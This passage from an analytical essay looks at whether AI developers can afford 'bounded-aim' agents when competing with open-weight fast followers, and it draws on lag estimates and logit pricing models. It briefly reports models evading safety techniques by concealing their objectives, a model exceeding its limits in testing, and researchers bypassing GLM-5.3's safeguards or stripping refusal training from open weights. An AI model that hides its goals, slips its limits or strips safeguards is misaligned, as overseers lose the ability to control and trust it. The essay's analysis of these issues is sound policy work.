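Tech Trenches points out that the commitment was in force when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion and gone when they valued it at $380 billion. A plausible explanation is that a pause would have cost more at the higher valuation, which rested on the expectation that Anthropic would stay at the frontier. Money raised on that expectation leaves a company less freedom to pause than the amount suggests. The post's title suggests that the company keeps the promises it can afford, which is a less plausible explanation because Anthropic could raise more money at the higher valuation and, in that sense, could better afford a pause.

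Anthropic had no visible sales at stake when it changed the policy, because it wasn't pausing anything at the time. It gave up a promise about the future, and we can't tell from its later growth whether doing so gained it customers.

In April 2025, OpenAI had written a similar exception into its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had contained a comparable exception since 2024.

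A developer with a bounded-aim design might limit its agents to €1,000 of spending and eight hours of work per task, but include such a clause so that it can respond if a rival removes its limits. If the rival did so, the developer could raise its own limits to €5,000 and 40 hours and still be the more careful company. If the rival had the same clause and a third developer had no limits, both companies could loosen theirs. The least restrained developer would then influence everyone's bounds, much as in Polborn's model. However, a developer may be more willing to adopt a bound if it knows it can abandon one it cannot afford.

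Developers now say fairly openly that they don't want to hold back alone. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow the development of more capable AI unless the rest of the industry does too, and OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on capability limits. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's structure will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also wondered whether companies would rethink their guardrails as competition increased, and some companies' policies on severe risks suggest that they already have.

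### The nearest thing to bounded aims

Limiting a system's aims can cost a developer more than delaying a release, because the lost sales continue for as long as the limit applies. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra €100 million a month. Delaying it by two months costs €200 million once. A limit that lowers sales by €10 million a month costs more than the delay after 20 months, and the losses continue with every later model. A company that accepts short delays may therefore refuse a permanent limit.

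Microsoft came closest to announcing a bounded-aim program. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, proposed to build very advanced AI for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, and to keep it within limits. He contrasted this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. In an interview the following month, he said Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control.

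A system that works only on medical diagnosis has a bounded scope, but it might still pursue that objective as far as it can. Suleyman did not say at what level such a system should stop or estimate how much the limits would reduce performance.

In March 2026, Microsoft relieved Suleyman of responsibility for its Copilot assistant so that he could concentrate on building models. The speech and image models his division released that spring were narrow in scope, but so are other companies' speech and image models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's general-purpose models, and in November it bought non-voting shares in Anthropic. It can promise restraint in its own models with little risk of losing customers, because those who want something less restrained can still buy it from Microsoft. The announcement therefore shows that a large company is willing to aim for limited AI, but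 not that it would accept losing customers to do so.

Developers' published rules for model behavior come closer to a working bound. Besides the scopes and shutdown timers described earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids models from pursuing certain aims for their own sake, including avoiding shutdown and accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways. It also encourages Claude to bring work to an orderly close if no human seems to know that a process is still running, or if activity keeps growing around a settled question.

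That last instruction is a kind of stopping rule, and it would apply to the purchasing agent that keeps bargaining after finding an acceptable supplier. But it covers unusual situations and doesn't set a target for ordinary work. If the customer wants the lowest price and is watching, Claude may keep looking for a lower one. Neither the ban on accumulating resources nor OpenAI's scopes limit how hard a model tries.

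These rules probably do the developers very little commercial harm. Customers don't want an agent that collects passwords or runs up bills for no reason, and they can often authorize more if a job requires it. So two leading competitors can keep some limits on their agents and still grow quickly, although perhaps only because the performance gap is close to zero or even negative.

How well the models follow their limits is also uncertain. GPT-6.1 Astra evidently didn't follow its limits well enough, and OpenAI caught the problem in testing. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A developer could use its slack to build a bounded product and still sell one that doesn't stay within its bounds.

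### The same freedom can pay for a faster race

Voting control lets founders pursue ambitious plans as well as cautious ones over investors' objections. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be unfortunate, but being too late to superintelligence would be worse. If he lacked a majority, shareholders might have forced him to slow down. In this case weak discipline from investors made the race faster, which is close to what Jensen expected of managers who have cash and want growth.

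Anthropic's founders have given away some of their shareholders' wealth for reasons other than profit. The company put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit. They were worth some $70 billion at the offer price. The gift only dilutes the other owners, without making Claude less useful or taking computing power away from the next model. A bounded product could be less useful, and it might lose customers whose payments would have funded computing power for that model.

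The company's spending plans also favor speed. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. In the November version of the filing, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Rijo expects meeting that definition to trigger extra safety rules. The plan gives the founders another reason not to bound the agents that do Anthropic's research, because the company expects its survival to depend on them.

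## Open-weight models and fast followers

A frontier developer could win over its customers, investors and founders to a bounded-aim design and still lose the room to keep it because of a company that hasn't reached the frontier yet. A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leaders' level some months later, usually at lower cost. Many are Chinese companies that also publish their models' weights. Suppose three frontier developers all sell agents that stop at the first acceptable result, and six months later a follower publishes a model that is nearly as good and keeps working past that point. The three can then keep their design only if enough customers find the follower's model too weak or too much trouble to use.

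### How far behind they are

To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model, one that only its developer can distribute, first reached it. The research group Epoch AI did this in October 2025 with an index that combines many benchmarks, and in May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the months since January. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only the ability to attack computer systems. So does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a separate Epoch AI index. The newest general estimate is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

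| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
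| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from 3 to 4 months may mean nothing, because the first estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI calculated the average differently the second time. Followers do seem to have narrowed the gap on cyber tasks, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the cyber gap had stayed about the same since July. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

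Part of the disagreement comes from how catching up is defined. In its May estimate, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the estimated lag grows from four months to six.

The choice of test matters even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old models. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, found it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 96% in one mathematics contest, a point above Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train harder for public benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

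Eight months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times as high.

The lag also varies by field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited its benchmark scores as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 well below the frontier on cyber tasks. In 41 attempts to build an exploit, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the leading models did so in about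 20. Followers also seem to take longer to catch up in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

The lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, so a buyer that won't use Chinese models faces a lag almost twice as long.

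All of these figures compare models that the public can use, and the leading developers often have better ones they haven't released. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower matches it in August, the public lag is four months but the full lag is seven. Followers can hold models back too, although Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights within five weeks of releasing the model. The full lag is more relevant to a race to build the next generation, while the public lag matters more for selling agents, because customers can't buy an unreleased model.

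### Lower prices and thinner margins

A cheap follower forces the leaders to cut prices or lose customers, and either way they have less profit to spend on a bounded product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. By August 2026 Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive".

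How much a customer saves by switching to a follower depends on which model it replaces. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Closed developers already sell cheap models of their own, so some of the price pressure that people attribute to open-weight models would exist without them.

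Followers may also charge more as they improve. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the leader's price.

### What an entrant does to the break-even gap

The invented example of three developers with €20 subscriptions shows how little room a follower might leave. Each developer has a markup of €14, and fixed costs take 80% of its profit. In the logit model, an option's share is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Buying nothing has a weight of 1 and each developer has a weight of 3, so buying nothing has a 10% share and each developer has 30%.

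An open-weight developer with a weight of 2 then enters the market. If it charges €5 a month, the average buyer values its product about €19 less than an incumbent's. It still attracts a sixth of all potential buyers because its price is low and tastes vary widely.

The alternatives to any one incumbent used to have a total weight of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and now have 9. An incumbent's odds of making a sale depend on its own weight divided by this total, so the entrant hurts it exactly as much as a fall in its own quality of

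ln(9/7) ≈ 0.25.

That uses up most of the room, cutting the break-even gap from 0.31 to 0.06 (from €3 a month to about 60 cents). A second entrant of the same kind would make the gap negative. If fixed costs are light, at 30% of profit, the gap falls only from 1.50 to 1.25 (from almost €15 to about €12).

This calculation assumes that the other two incumbents keep their old prices. The next table, for heavy fixed costs, also shows what happens if they adjust their prices. The entrant's price stays the same throughout because companies that host open-weight models already sell close to cost.

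| Who adopts the bound | Break-even gap without the entrant | With the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, rivals keep their prices | 0.31 (€3.00) | 0.06 (€0.60) |
| One developer, rivals adjust their prices | 0.34 (€3.30) | 0 |
| All three developers | 1.10 (€11.00) | 0 |

After the incumbents cut their prices in response to the entrant, each earns almost exactly enough to cover its fixed cost, even without a bound.

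The entrant reduces the room for a bound most when all three developers share it, because customers who dislike the limits can now buy from the entrant instead of buying nothing. For the three developers together, the entrant raises the weight of the alternatives from 1 to 3, which reduces their room by ln(3), or 1.10, and leaves them with none. Any agreement among frontier developers to bound their systems would therefore have to deal with followers as well.

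The weight of 2 is invented, and in the logit model the entrant takes customers from everyone in proportion to their shares. A real follower would probably take mostly routine work, so a developer that serves demanding customers would lose less than the table shows.

### A shorter lead to spend

A developer can use some of its lead, the time before the next developer reaches the same level, to be cautious. It can delay a release or sell a bounded system that performs only as well as an older unbounded one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts a leading company's lead at 2 to 9 months. If a developer is six months ahead and a bound sets its product back by four months of progress, the product is still two months ahead of its closest competitor. If the lead shrinks to three months, the same bound puts the product a month behind.

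The nearest competitor is usually another frontier developer, so followers rarely determine how much of its lead a single developer can give up. They matter more when the leaders hold back together, because how long they can do so depends on the closest follower that hasn't joined them. On the index that Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 368 points, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. If a bound lowered every frontier model's score by more than 31 points, Kimi would be the highest-scoring model available.

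Because Anthropic had a lead, restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders a head start of about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the organizations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, the Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits on its own but had no meaningful safeguards.

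Five months were useful because defenders could do substantial work in that time. It is harder to rely on a lead to offset the competitive disadvantage of a bounded-aim design, because the developer needs an advantage for as long as the product is on sale. Each new generation would have to regain the ground lost to the bound.

### An unbounded alternative

A follower's model can be worse than a bounded frontier model at almost everything and still attract customers who need what the bound rules out. Figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, allow a rough calculation of how soon that happens. They are based on data from METR, a research organization that rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months on this measure, which means the best closed model handles tasks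 about 1.74 times as long. If the closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the open one can complete tasks of about seven hours.

Suppose a frontier developer limited its agents to eight-hour tasks. At first it would lose no customers to open models, because they couldn't do longer tasks either. But Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, so they would pass eight hours in less than a month. Customers with longer tasks could then switch to an open model. The developer would have to keep raising its limit to keep them, so a fixed limit would lose it more business over time even if nothing about the product changed.

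By the same figures, closed models have a doubling time of 5.5 months, so open models would catch up within a year. That extrapolation looks doubtful, because neither Epoch AI's general index nor AISI's latest cyber results show the lag shrinking that fast.

### Taking the bound out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI says that users with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards without retraining it, using simple techniques that worked in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of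 other open-weight models.

These tests concern refusals, and a bounded aim might be easier or harder to remove than refusals, depending on where the developer puts it. If it consists of a spending cap and a shutdown timer in the software around the model, users can run the model without that software. If the developer trained the model to stop at an acceptable result, users would have to retrain it to carry on, which takes data and some skill. However, one capable person could do this and publish the modified weights for everyone else.

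Most businesses would have no reason to remove the bound from a published model, since a company that wants its invoices paid gains nothing from an agent that keeps working afterward. Ordinary customers would therefore probably leave the bound in place. The people who most want an unbounded agent would probably remove it, and they are also the users safety researchers worry about most.

A frontier developer can avoid this problem by not publishing its weights. It then still has to compete with the followers that do.

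### What holds followers back

Followers have stayed close behind the leaders for years without overtaking them for long. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. FutureSearch, which publishes machine-written forecasts, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will top a major leaderboard for at least a quarter of 2027.

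Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than their leading American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia's best chips, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028, an increase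 of about three-quarters over more than a year. The amount of new AI capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months.

A company with a tenth of a leader's computing power can still try to use what it has more efficiently. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways to do so and doubts that the first two, inventing better methods and copying published or leaked ones, help followers much more than leaders. Inventing methods requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Leaders can copy methods too, and even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, which helps explain why the lag doesn't fall to zero.

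The most promising way for a follower to catch up is to train on the answers of a leader's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that the method makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power but probably not a tenfold one. Smaller models trained this way are also less capable than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a graduate-level science test, while a small model trained on its answers scored 49.1%.

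Followers that train on the outputs of leaders' models can learn from them only what the leaders allow those models to produce. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why K3 had poor cyber results, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks. If so, leaders that sold only bounded agents would mostly give followers examples of agents that stop, and the followers' models might pick up some of that restraint without the followers intending it. But followers also train their models by trial and error on their own tasks, which could easily undo it.

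Low prices haven't won followers most of the money either, as the spending on OpenRouter showed.

Companies can also stop publishing weights. Meta's founder argued for open models in 2024, but by 2026 the company was keeping its newest ones closed, and Alibaba has moved in the same direction. Baidu, by contrast, began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. A closed follower could still undercut the leaders, but other companies couldn't sell its model at cost, and users couldn't retrain it.

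Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. But in November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the US government and the leading labs as acting simultaneously against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, and training on American models' answers. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine. If this halves the entrant's weight to 1 in the logit example, a single developer with heavy fixed costs could survive a gap of about €1.70 a month instead of €0.60, and three developers with a shared bound could survive a gap of about €4 instead of none.

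### Where followers set the pace

Followers have the most influence over routine work, where their models are already good enough. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that models cheaper than frontier AI could do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the price. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can manage tasks of under eight hours.

Fast followers' models are good enough for most of the back-office jobs, such as paying invoices, in which customers lose least from a bound on the agent's aims. A developer selling a bounded invoice agent would therefore worry less about its performance than its price. The developer might match the followers' prices if stopping early saves enough computing power, but those sales could hardly pay for frontier training.

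For long and difficult work, such as large software projects, research or finding security flaws, the developer of a bounded system has to keep up with other frontier developers. AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four months on short cyber tasks but by nearly seven in a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. It treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Customers pay high prices for work at this level, so the developer has more profit to offset a performance gap. But in four to eight months, open models may be able to do jobs that only closed models can do today, so the developer has to earn most of its money from each kind of job before then.

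### When the follower is the one with the bound

A follower could also sell the bounded design itself, and its lower costs would help. Suppose a closed follower enters the example with a weight of 2 and fixed costs a tenth of each incumbent's, in line with the difference in computing power. By the same formula, its break-even gap is 1.93, or about €19 a month, compared with €3 for an incumbent before any entrant arrives. At that gap, it would cover its costs while serving only about 3% of potential buyers. A small developer that doesn't try to lead may therefore have much more room for a bounded-aim design than a frontier developer.

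A follower has to keep its weights closed to use that room. The calculation assumes a markup of about €12 before the bound, and if the follower published its weights, other companies would soon sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Some of them would probably offer a version without the bound.

Open weights could instead help companies that don't train models. A maker of hospital software could take an open-weight model, restrict what it may do, specify when it must stop, and sell the result as part of its product. It would pay almost none of the cost of developing the model. AISI also points out that no provider can later change or withdraw a model that a company runs itself. The hospital would be buying the whole product, limits included, and would have little reason to remove them.

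Such products would mostly spread bounded aims among systems that are some months behind the frontier. They would have little effect on the more capable agents that frontier developers sell, and even less on the ones those developers use for their own research. A follower that built bounded systems would influence the frontier only if it won enough customers for the leaders to copy its limits.
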